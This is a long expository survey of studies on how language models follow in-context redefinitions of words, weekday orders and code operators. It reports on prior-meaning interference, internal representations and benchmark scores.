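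Wang found that a stronger prior predicted more interference. Wang measured the prior by giving the models a prompt without any definition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and recording how far "hospital" was ahead of "forest". Each extra point of that lead predicted 0.114 points more interference, after controlling for word frequency, the number of tokens and several other differences. The slope was between 0.15 and 0.20 for three of the four kinds of redefinition, but for opposites it was 0.026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

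These slopes are more interesting than their size suggests. If a definition simply added a fixed amount to the score of "forest", the prior's lead would carry over in full, and the slope would be close to 1. If the definition suspended the old meaning completely, the slope would be 0. A value between 0.1 and 0.2 suggests that the definition removes most of the prior's influence and leaves a residue. (The comparison is rough, because part of the lead reflects how common the two answers are in general, and that part is the same in the neutral prompt.)

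The same analysis found less interference in larger models. *Inverse Scaling* found the opposite trend, but over a much wider range of sizes. Instruction tuning was also associated with less interference overall, although in the simple averages it raised interference in the two smallest pairs of models and lowered it in the three larger pairs.

### Restoring the lost margin

Wang then used activation patching to find which internal vectors could undo the interference. These experiments covered only opposites, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and only items where the model had shown interference. Since the prior didn't predict interference for opposites, the experiments can't explain why it predicted interference for words like "doctor".

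The prompts have the form "In this game, small means big", followed by a question asking for a synonym of "small". Wang ran the neutral version, stored its vectors, and copied them into the conflict run at up to three positions: "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question. As in the experiments on split words, recovery is the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes. Here the gap is in the logit of "big" minus the logit of "tiny" at the end of the prompt.

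Patching all three positions restored almost the whole margin, with average recoveries between 0.92 and 1.06. The best pair was always the two occurrences of "small", which recovered between 0.59 and 0.89 at the same layer. This comparison favours the three-position patch, because Wang chose the layer where that patch worked best. Patching only the two occurrences of "small" can also work very well near the input, but there it amounts to replacing the word in the prompt.

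Patching only one occurrence was sometimes worse than not patching at all. When Wang patched only the "small" in the definition, recovery was −2.46 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −3.33 in the tuned Gemma-2-2B, and close to zero in the other three models. A likely reason is that the definition and the question then seem to be about different words, so the definition no longer applies to the question.

The vector at "big" is the most informative of the three. The token is the same in both prompts, so its vector can differ only because attention has brought in information from earlier words. Wang kept the correct patches at both occurrences of "small" but took the vector at "big" from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and its average was negative in every model.

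In the untuned Gemma-2-2B, the correct three-position patch lowered the distractor's logit by 3.72 and left the target's almost unchanged. The vector from the other item lowered the distractor's logit further, by 6.02, but lowered the target's by 8.04, so the model was less likely to prefer the new answer even though the old one had become weaker. A method for making models follow definitions could therefore look successful if its developers checked only that "hospital" had become less likely.

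However, the other item usually had a different target too. A vector taken from a definition of "hot" as "cold" presumably carries information about "cold", which we would expect to hurt performance on "big" whether or not the model links each word to its new meaning. Wang suggests taking vectors from items that share the same target, which would show whether the link itself matters.

### A later sentence can reverse the definition

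In these prompts, the question immediately follows the definition. Real documents contain other text, some of which may use the redefined word in its usual sense. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) studied the effect of one extra sentence. They tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words.

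In one example, the model is given an instruction to interpret the word "letter" as if it were "mouse", and then completes "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all 870 word pairs, the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) rose from 0% to 59%, while the probability of the usual word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. This is a large effect for one instruction, especially as the model had to use the word in a new sentence, not just repeat the definition.

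Next, they inserted a sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence, without saying that it had anything to do with the definition. It used one of the two words either normally or in a place where the other word belongs. This gives four combinations:

| Definition | Inserted sentence | Relation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Reinforcing | Almost none |
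| "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Competing | Switches from "letter" to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Contradicting | Switches from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Compatible | "Mouse" weakens, but no switch |

The same sentences had a strong effect only after a definition had linked the two words. Without one, they hardly changed the model's answers. After "The letter eats crumbs", for instance, the model didn't start using "letter" for mice, and the probability of "mouse" rose by about 5 points.

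All these results come from one model, released in 2024, that answered without first reasoning in writing. The 870 pairs are less varied than they sound, because they reuse the same 30 words and many mix parts of speech, such as "truth" and "run". But the reversals also appeared when Goworek and Dubossarsky reworded the instruction in four ways for 56 of the pairs.

### Is the reversal a fault?

People also reinterpret an instruction based on what comes next. Goworek and Dubossarsky give the example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks "Do we have some orange juice left?" The question may change what the listener thinks the speaker wants, though it doesn't cancel the request. They offer this as an analogy and don't claim that the model reasons the same way.

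Wang gives a reason to be stricter with definitions than with claims. A glossary entry that defines "doctor" as "forest" stipulates how to read the word within the document, so it can't turn out to be false in the way a claim can. It makes sense to weigh a doubtful claim against prior knowledge, but a model that treats the definition as uncertain evidence and mixes it with its prior will keep some of the old meaning where it should have none. The model shouldn't forget the old meaning altogether, because it still needs it for other texts.

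Whether a reversal breaks such a stipulation depends on the case. The competing reversal is fairly easy to defend, because the instruction defines how to read "letter" but doesn't forbid calling a mouse a mouse. "Mouse" was an acceptable ending from the start, and it becomes a better one after the prompt has used the word normally. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that the instruction is about interpreting words, while the test measures which word the model writes.

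The contradicting case also looks like a fault, because the model's completions don't fit a consistent reading of the prompt. If "mouse" means "letter" and letters eat crumbs, the two words may have swapped meanings, which would justify saying that the cat chased a "letter". But then the model should also complete "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the" with "mouse". In the reworded prompts that applied the definition "for the rest of this conversation", the inserted sentence raised "letter" by about 50 points in both incomplete sentences. The model had adopted the new usage in the sentence about the cat but dropped the definition in the sentence about mail, where it applied.

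Another rewording limited the definition to "the next sentence only". When a sentence is inserted before the incomplete one, this definition has expired by the time the model reaches the incomplete sentence, so going back to "mouse" is correct. A definition given "for the rest of this conversation" still applies. A model that tracked how long the definition lasted should therefore return to "mouse" more readily under the first wording. However, inserting "The mouse eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" by 20 points under the first wording and by 34 under the second. The two wordings may have started from different probabilities, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that the model was tracking how long the definition lasted.

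A much simpler explanation is that the model favours a word that has just appeared. In both reversals, the more likely word is the one in the inserted sentence. Repetition can't fully explain the results, since the sentences had little effect without a definition, and "mouse" became less likely in the compatible case even though the sentence contained it. Perhaps the definition makes both words plausible, and the model then favours the one used more recently. Goworek and Dubossarsky looked only at the model's output and left the mechanism open.

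### Why small changes of wording matter

The results so far suggest that the old meaning remains available after the prompt defines a new one. Wang found a residue of the old meaning in the probabilities, and inserted sentences can easily bring the old word back. The answer the user sees depends on the margin between the probabilities of the old and new answers, and the wording of the prompt shifts that margin.

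Wang's four kinds of prompt all state the definition explicitly, but they present it as a rule of a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document, or a meaning for one passage only. The average interference in four models was:

| Model | Game | Glossary | Technical document | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.68 | 3.01 | 3.23 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 3.46 | 0.72 | −0.32 | 1.37 |
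| Mistral-7B, tuned | 5.00 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 1.38 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 2.44 |

Averaged over all 11 models, the game prompt produced the most interference (3.15) and the technical document the least (1.75). But the order differs between models, and even between the tuned and untuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, so a wording that works well with one model may work poorly with another. The game prompt also has a question-and-answer layout and asks for a single word or phrase, so the differences in interference aren't due only to how the prompts introduce the definition.

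The effect of a new wording depends on how far ahead the correct answer was. Suppose that only "forest" and "hospital" are possible answers and that the new wording moves the margin by 3.5 points towards "hospital". If "forest" was 8 points ahead, its probability falls from 99.97% to about 99%, and hardly anyone will notice. If it was 2 points ahead, its probability falls from 88% to 18%, and the model appears to have stopped following the definition. When the two answers are nearly level, the model gives different answers when a user repeats the question. When "hospital" is far ahead, the model uses the old meaning nearly every time.

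Wu and Xiao recorded which meaning GPT-6 Astra followed, but not by what margin. Its score of 99.8% could mean that the old meaning has almost no influence left, or that it still has some, but not enough to change the answers on these short items. Repeating the test with ordinary uses of the redefined word between the definition and the question would help to tell these apart, because errors should start to appear if the margin is narrow.

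## Weekdays in a new order: what happens to the representation

A prompt can change the meaning of one word, as when it defines "doctor" as "forest", or change how a whole group of words relate to each other, as when it states that Monday comes straight after Wednesday. The days of the week make a good test because researchers already know how language models arrange them internally. They can check whether this arrangement changes to match the order in the prompt or keeps the calendar order from the model's weights.

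### Seven days on a ring

To see the arrangement, researchers run a model on many sentences that contain a day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They record the vector at the day's token in one layer and average the vectors for each day. This gives seven points in a space with thousands of dimensions. To plot them, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. With two suitable directions as axes, the days form a ring in calendar order.

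Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this ring in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with a method that didn't search specifically for weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and grouped the entries that point in similar directions. One group responded to days of the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the order without relying on a plot. In all three models they tested, the shortest of the 360 possible closed routes through the seven weekday points visited the days in calendar order.

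A model can represent the weekdays as a ring without being able to calculate with them. Karkada and colleagues showed that the months can form a ring just because of the words they occur with, and the same may be true of weekdays. Engels and colleagues asked three models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has the ring but answered 8 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B 29.

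In those two models the ring does affect the answer. Engels and colleagues numbered the days from 0 to 6 and trained a probe to map the vector for day $a$ to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right)$$

on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's place, set everything else in the vector to its average, and let the model finish. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

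Researchers disagree about whether the space between two days on the ring has any meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved the vector about as far. When the researchers moved a day's vector halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted time for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in another direction changed it by one to two hours. The days therefore look more like seven separate points than parts of a continuous circle, so a model that fully adopted a new order would have to rearrange those points.

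### Learning a map from examples

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples in a prompt can rearrange a model's vectors. The researchers placed words with no obvious order, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then generated a list of words by a random walk, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. The prompt contained only this list, not the grid, and the model had to continue it. For a second task, they placed ten words on a ring and listed random pairs of neighbours.

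They gave these lists to Llama-3.1-8B and averaged each word's vectors over the latest 50 tokens. With a short list, the first two principal components showed no grid. As the list grew, the words moved into their positions on the hidden grid. When the hidden structure was a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as we would expect of two fruits, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

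Plots of a few selected directions can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the grid have similar vectors:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector of word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the hidden structure is a line with "apple" at one end, "sand" in the middle and "orange" at the other end. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each word a single number instead of a vector. Before the model has seen any examples, the two fruits are close together and "sand" is far away:

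| | apple | sand | orange | Energy | Share of all squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 96% |
| After | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 33% |

The sum includes each pair of neighbours in both directions, so the first energy is 2 × (4² + 3²) = 50 and the second is 2 × (2² + 2²) = 16. "Apple" and "orange" aren't neighbours, so the sum leaves out the distance between them.

The energy would also fall if all the vectors shrank or became identical. The last column shows the energy divided by the same sum over all pairs, neighbours or not, which corrects for shrinking. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with vectors rescaled to the same overall spread and got similar but noisier results.

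In Llama, the energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works out the structure first and uses it afterwards. To check whether the model was just copying each word's neighbours from earlier in the list, they calculated how accuracy would rise if copying became possible once a word had appeared once or twice. The real curves had a different shape, though a slower or less reliable form of copying could still fit them. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests for copying more directly by mixing stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk in one prompt. Simple copying would collect evidence at the same rate from both structures, so a difference in rate would count against it.

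A simple mechanism might also explain part of the map. Attention often adds information from the previous token to the current one, and in a random walk the previous token is always a neighbour. The vector for "sand", averaged over many occurrences, would then include some information from its neighbours "apple" and "orange". This would bring the vectors for the three words closer together even if the model represented nothing about the structure as a whole.

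The map has some effect on the output, whatever produces it. Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the last word in the list to match those of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 77%. The researchers describe the effect as real but incomplete.

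### Shuffled weekdays

Park and colleagues then replaced the unrelated words with the seven days of the week, placed in random order on a ring. As before, the model received only pairs of neighbours, but now the examples contradicted the usual order of the week, which it had learned in training.

The calendar ring remained in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, and the energy fell only in those components. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents the new structure but that the new structure can't dominate the old one.

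The model's predictions, by contrast, followed the calendar at first, but this tendency soon weakened, and with enough examples the model mostly predicted neighbours in the new order. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, not by how much they affect the answer, so the calendar ring can account for more of the variation while having less influence on the next word. Park and colleagues changed components only in the tasks with unrelated words, so they have no direct evidence of how much each weekday ring contributes to the predictions.

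### Stating the order as a rule

*Context is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its prompts gave the model the new order directly instead of leaving it to infer the order from examples. Each prompt introduced a "redefined calendar", listed the days in a scrambled order, stated that the last day leads back to the first and that the normal order didn't apply, and then asked a question such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" David and Fomin recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the layers. For each day, they averaged this vector over six wordings and step counts from one to six.

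They measured how well the seven averages fitted a given order with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It compares two sets of distances:

$$D_{ij}=1-\cos(\tilde c_i,\tilde c_j),\qquad T_{ij}=\min(|i-j|,\,7-|i-j|)$$

*D* is the distance between the vectors of two days, measured after subtracting the average of all seven vectors. *T* is the number of steps between the two days around the ring, which is 1, 2 or 3. If the scrambled list puts Monday right after Wednesday, the two days are one step apart in the new order but two steps apart in the calendar. The score is the rank correlation between *D* and *T* over all 21 pairs of days. It is high when days that are few steps apart have similar vectors, and near zero when the order is unrelated to the distances. Because *T* has only three values and the measured distances rarely tie, the highest score we would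 normally expect is about 0.94.

The scores below are averages over ten scrambled orders:

| Model | New order | Calendar order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 |

In Gemma-31B, the representation of the weekdays fits the new order almost as well as possible and no longer fits the calendar order at all. In Qwen-9B, it still mainly follows the calendar order. An eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 0.08 for the new order.

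David and Fomin say that the new order cleanly dominates only in their larger models. The weekday scores don't fit this well. Gemma-E2B is the smallest model in its family but still clearly favours the new order, and Qwen-9B does worse than Qwen-4B. With scrambled months, Qwen-9B scored +0.60 for the new order and +0.19 for the old one. Model family and the particular words seem to matter as well as size.

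David and Fomin tested whether the model just attaches new labels to the old ring by replacing the new order with a hierarchy, in which one day is the "parent" of two others. In Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, the ring disappeared and the vectors for the days were grouped by their level in the hierarchy, an arrangement that relabelling a ring cannot produce.

However, some of the effect may come from the question itself, since most prompts asked the model to count steps in the new order. When the prompt only mentioned a day, the new order still led the calendar order, but its lead shrank from 0.90 to 0.52 in Gemma-31B and from 0.68 to 0.41 in Qwen-27B.

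### Swapping one day for another

David and Fomin used a form of activation patching to test how the model reaches its answer. Suppose the question is which day comes one step after Monday. They replaced the vector at "Monday" with the vector for Friday from the same kind of prompt. If the scrambled list puts Sunday after Friday, a model that uses the swapped vector should answer "Sunday" if it follows the list and "Saturday" if it follows the calendar.

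In Gemma-31B, the answer followed the scrambled list for all 42 pairs of days in each of two orders. With the normal calendar in the prompt, the same swap always produced the calendar answer. A random vector of the same length produced the expected answer at about the chance rate, so the unusual input alone doesn't explain the effect.

David and Fomin argue that this rules out a stored look-up and shows that the model uses the new map. It does rule out a fixed table of which day follows which, since the same swap gave different answers under different lists. But the prompt contains the new order, so a model could find "Friday" in the list and copy the next day without using the ring-shaped arrangement of vectors. David and Fomin acknowledge that although the test shows that the model reads the day's identity at that position, it doesn't show that the answer comes from the ring.

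Questions with more than one step fit this simpler explanation. When Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B had to answer at once, both got every one-step question about the scrambled order right, but across all questions from one to six steps they were right only 57% and 44% of the time. If each number of steps had equally many questions, their accuracy for two to six steps was about 48% and 33%. Both models stayed near 100% on the same questions about the normal calendar. When prompted to write out every step, they reached 100% and 99% in the scrambled order. They could evidently move from one day to the next in the new order but couldn't reliably jump several days ahead.

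The study is a preprint from the company Zenity, and its causal evidence is fairly narrow. The swap test covered seven models from two families, with two scrambled orders each. Only Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B gave the clean result under both the scrambled and the normal order.

### How far the two studies conflict

The headline results sound incompatible, but the experiments differ in several ways at once:

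| | Park and colleagues | David and Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new order | Pairs of neighbouring days | A stated rule |
| Position of the vectors | The days' own tokens | The last token of the prompt |
| Main models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B |
| Test of dominance | Largest principal components | Rank correlation over all dimensions |

The token position matters most for interpreting the results. David and Fomin also took vectors from other positions in Gemma-31B's prompt and still found the calendar order at the day's own token. The new order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence, where the two studies largely agree.

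The day in the question comes after the rule, so attention could already have added information about the new order to the day's vector. Apparently the model leaves its representation of "Monday" mostly unchanged and combines it with the rule later. The swap test fits this, since the vector at the day determined which day the model started from, and the rest of the prompt determined which day followed.

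In Park and colleagues' task, the model has no later position where it could do this. It must predict the next day in the list directly from the current day's token. The vector at that token has to encode both the current day and the next one, which might explain why it contains both rings.

After enough examples, Llama-3.1-8B developed a ring in the new order and predicted the right neighbours. When the prompt stated a rule instead, David and Fomin found almost no trace of the new order. These results count against the idea that a rule simply works better than examples, but the comparison is rough. David and Fomin used the instruction-tuned version, whereas Park and colleagues mainly used the untuned one, and the vectors came from different positions. Giving both kinds of prompt to the same models, and recording vectors at both positions, would show which difference matters.

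### Encoding a structure without being able to use it

Even when a new structure is clearly present in a model's vectors, the model may be unable to use it for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), using Park and colleagues' random walks on unrelated words, with grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The open models they tested were Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B. The vectors generally came to reflect the hidden structure, as in the original study.

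The first test changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, it formed the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model could continue it. In the other, the user gave the walk in a message and asked for the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second, and longer walks didn't help. The vectors during the walk reflected the structure about equally well in both versions, if anything slightly better in the second, so a worse representation can't explain the failures.

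In the second test, adaptive world modelling, the walk was followed by several examples of a hidden rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Since the words are unrelated, it could only work out the answer from their positions on the grid.

On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models were right about 40% of the time, whether the rule was one step down or two. For the one-step rule, picking at random from the words that had appeared next to the given word in the walk would be right 33.3% of the time. On the lines, the same strategy would be right more than half the time.

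That strategy doesn't work for two steps, but elimination could also produce many of the right answers, so the 40% there is less impressive than it looks. Only eight pairs of words on this grid are two steps apart vertically, and the prompt showed six of them. The examples and the question therefore used 13 of the 16 words, and the answer was one of the remaining three. A model that picked among those three at random would be right a third of the time.

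To check whether the models had trouble with the rule itself, Lepori and colleagues gave them the coordinates of every word. Accuracy was typically much higher, with some models above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. So the main difficulty was using a map that the models had to infer from the walk. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in the part of the prompt with the examples than during the walk, so the models had formed the map but didn't fully carry it over to the next task.

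Models that reason in writing before they answer could avoid this problem by writing the map down. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on walks of 1,500 tokens. Some did much better than the open models when the map was a line, but accuracy collapsed when it was a grid. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The two Gemini models solved the grid tasks almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. The models' accuracy improved when they were told the size of the grid and that the examples linked one position to another, but they still made errors.

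Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when Lepori and colleagues limited its written reasoning to 128 tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning, especially when it only had to continue a walk on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash's written reasoning can contain mistakes, and that without that reasoning the model has to rely on the map in its vectors.

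## Operators and function names with exchanged meanings in code

Changing what a symbol means leaves much less room for dispute in code than in ordinary language. When a prompt redefines π, people can disagree about whether the Earth's surface area should change. In code, the rules of the programming language fix what each symbol does, and a computer can run the program to get the right answer. Researchers can also change one rule without changing the rest of the language. Programmers do this in ordinary work too, giving `+` a new meaning for new types of data in languages such as Python and C++.

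### Two Python functions swap names

In Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. One line exchanges the two names:

```
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, the correct way to display the length of `x` is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` displays `x` itself and then crashes, because `len` now returns `None`, which has no length.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub and put a swap of this kind above each one. They then measured whether a model gave a higher probability to continuing with the original code, which the swap had made wrong, or with a version that had the two names exchanged to match. Every model they scored this way gave the wrong version the higher probability every time.

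In OPT and two generations of GPT-3, larger models tended to prefer the wrong version more strongly. Size made little difference in CodeGen, a model family trained on code. OpenAI's larger Codex model did better than the smaller one, but two models are too few to show a trend.

The wrong version was the original text from GitHub, so some models may have seen it in training, and larger models may have remembered it better. A second experiment suggests that memorisation is at most part of the explanation. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped functions that aren't built into Python, the GPT-3 models still preferred the original code, but less strongly. Memorisation should favour the original in both experiments, but built-in names have a much more fixed usual meaning, which may explain why swapping them had a stronger effect.

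They also showed chat models both versions and asked which was more likely to be correct. Random guessing would be right half the time. Two Claude models were right in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't work through the code first. In one conversation, though, ChatGPT correctly explained what the swap does and still went on defending `print(len(x))` through several rounds of questions.

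### A small language with its rules in the prompt

Newer models faced a similar conflict in PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Its programs use a small language based on C, with whole numbers, `if`, `while` and a few other commands. The prompt contains the program and a complete set of formal rules for running it. The rule for addition looks like the one on the left:

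$$\frac{v_3=v_1+v_2}{\langle v_1\ \texttt{+}\ v_2,\ \sigma\rangle\rightarrow v_3}\qquad\qquad\frac{v_3=v_1-v_2}{\langle v_1\ \texttt{+}\ v_2,\ \sigma\rangle\rightarrow v_3}$$

The part below the line shows an expression in the program, two numbers with a `+` between them. σ stands for the current values of the variables. The part above the line gives the result. In the rule on the right, `+` means subtraction.

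That second rule belongs to a condition called KeywordSwap, which exchanges `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Here is a three-line program under both sets of rules (leaving out the lines that declare the variables):

| Line | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|
| `a = 10;` | a is 10 | a is 10 |
| `b = a + 3;` | b is 13 | b is 7 |
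| `c = b - 4;` | c is 9 | c is 11 |

A model that applies the new rules in the second line but the usual ones in the third gets 3 for `c`. A model that does the reverse gets 17. The final value therefore shows which lines the model got wrong.

The other condition, KeywordObf, replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which a model has probably hardly ever seen. The rules define each letter, so the model has to use the definitions, as it would for invented words, but it has no familiar meanings to set aside. If a model can apply rules to these letters but not to a `+` that subtracts, the usual meaning of `+` is the likely obstacle.

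Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models on three tasks. In the first, the model gives the final value of every variable. In the second, it lists, in order, the rules that apply to short pieces of code that change no variable until the last step. In the third, it writes out the whole run, with every rule and all the values after each step. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, the fine-grained small-step semantics shown above and a coarser one called K.

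They first checked that the models could read the notation by asking them to match rules with English descriptions. Most models did this nearly perfectly, including when meanings were exchanged, so later failures are unlikely to come from misreading the formulas.

### When + means −

The results are clearest for the first task on the simplest programs, which are human-written and have a median length of 19 lines. The table gives the percentage of programs for which a model using the small-step rules got every final value right.

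| Model | No rules given | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning in writing | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

With the usual meanings, a high score doesn't show that a model follows the rules, because GPT-5-mini scores 100% without them. The last two columns are more informative. QwQ 32B gets 86% of the programs right when the rules define unfamiliar letters, so it can learn operators from the prompt and apply them, but it gets 7% when the same rules conflict with the usual meanings of `+` and `<`. In the 2022 pronoun puzzles, redefining familiar words lowered scores by at most about 8 points more than using invented words did.

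Part of that contrast comes from the scoring, since one wrong operation is enough for a program to be marked wrong. The median program in this set carries out nine assignments. If each assignment involved one exchanged operator and a model followed the new meaning 95% of the time, it would get all nine right in $0.95^9$, or about 63%, of cases, which is o3-mini's score. DeepSeek-Qwen's 3% would correspond to about 68% at each step. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a model that reads one `+` as addition is likely to read the next one the same way.

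Reasoning in writing raised Llama's score from 25% to 77% with the usual meanings, but its score with exchanged meanings fell from 5% to 2%. With the reordered weekdays, writing out every step brought two models to nearly 100%. The difference may be that those models could already take a single step in the new order and only needed help keeping track of many steps. Llama appears to use the old operator at each step, and writing the steps out doesn't correct that mistake.

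The notation also matters a great deal. For the same exchange of meanings, QwQ scored 7% with the small-step rules and 71% with K, while o3-mini scored 63% with the small-step rules and 41% with K. So how strongly the usual meaning interferes depends on how the prompt states the new one, as well as on the model and the symbol. The same was true of redefined words in ordinary prose.

In the second task, exchanged meanings did much less harm. With the small-step rules, no model lost more than 9 points, though o3-mini lost 28 with K. The task is a weak test of whether models rely on usual meanings, because the rule for `+` contains a `+`, and a model can often find it by matching the symbol without working out what the operator now does. Thimmaiah and colleagues nevertheless take the task as further evidence that models rely on usual meanings.

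### Long programs

The benchmark also includes programs that a language model translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines, and programs from a random generator, with a median of 794. The three models that did best on the simple programs had these scores, again for final values and small-step rules:

| Programs | Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
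| Translated | QwQ 32B | 82 | 4 | 63 |
| Translated | GPT-5-mini | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| Translated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Generated | QwQ 32B | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Generated | GPT-5-mini | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Generated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 39 | 47 |

According to the study's summary, accuracy drops by as much as 40 to 60 points when meanings change and complexity increases. That figure combines both effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls 60 points, from 99% on the simple programs with usual meanings to 39% on the generated programs with exchanged ones. Half of that drop comes from the switch to generated programs, since Gemini gets only 69% of them right even with the usual meanings. On the simple programs, exchanging the meanings lowers its accuracy by only one point.

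The changed meaning hurts QwQ far more than complexity does. QwQ loses 91 points on the simple programs. It loses only 15 on the generated programs, but that is because its score there could not fall any further.

Gemini's other 30 points are harder to attribute to a cause. Exchanged meanings hardly affect it in short programs but clearly do in long ones. This may be because even rare errors become likely over many assignments. A model that makes an error in 1% of assignments would complete a program with nine assignments correctly 91% of the time, but one with 86, the median for the generated set, only 42% of the time. If so, a small remaining influence of the old meaning would be hard to detect in short tests.

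This can't be the full explanation, because the translated programs also carry out many assignments, with a median of 62, yet the exchange lowers Gemini's score on them by only 7 points. The two sets differ far more in the length of their code and in how deeply they nest conditions and loops. Perhaps Gemini applies the rules less reliably across hundreds of lines of meaningless code. The new symbols also lower its score on the generated programs, by 22 points, even though they have no usual meaning to interfere. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from applying any unfamiliar rules to such a program.

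The third task, writing out the whole run, shows even less about changed meanings. Seven of the 11 models never got a simple program entirely right. Gemini scored 32% with the usual meanings and 35% with both kinds of changed rules. Its low score therefore reflects the difficulty of producing a long and exact record, with little interference from the usual meaning of `+`.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini date from 2025, and the leading models of 2026 may do considerably better. Gemini's result on the simple programs already shows that a model can disregard the usual meanings of a dozen operators at once.

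### Tokens or meanings?

Exchanging `+` and `-` replaces one ordinary token with another. The median number of tokens per program is the same in all three sets, so longer input or unusual token splits can't explain the losses in KeywordSwap.

Tokenisation might affect the results with KeywordObf, because the tokeniser breaks each Albanian letter into several tokens, and the median simple program grows from 81 tokens to 142. Thimmaiah and colleagues checked this by rerunning GPT-4o-mini with different unusual symbols that are each a single token.

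| Rules | Written reasoning | Albanian letters | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-step | No | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step | Yes | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| K | No | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| K | Yes | 18.1% | 16.9% |

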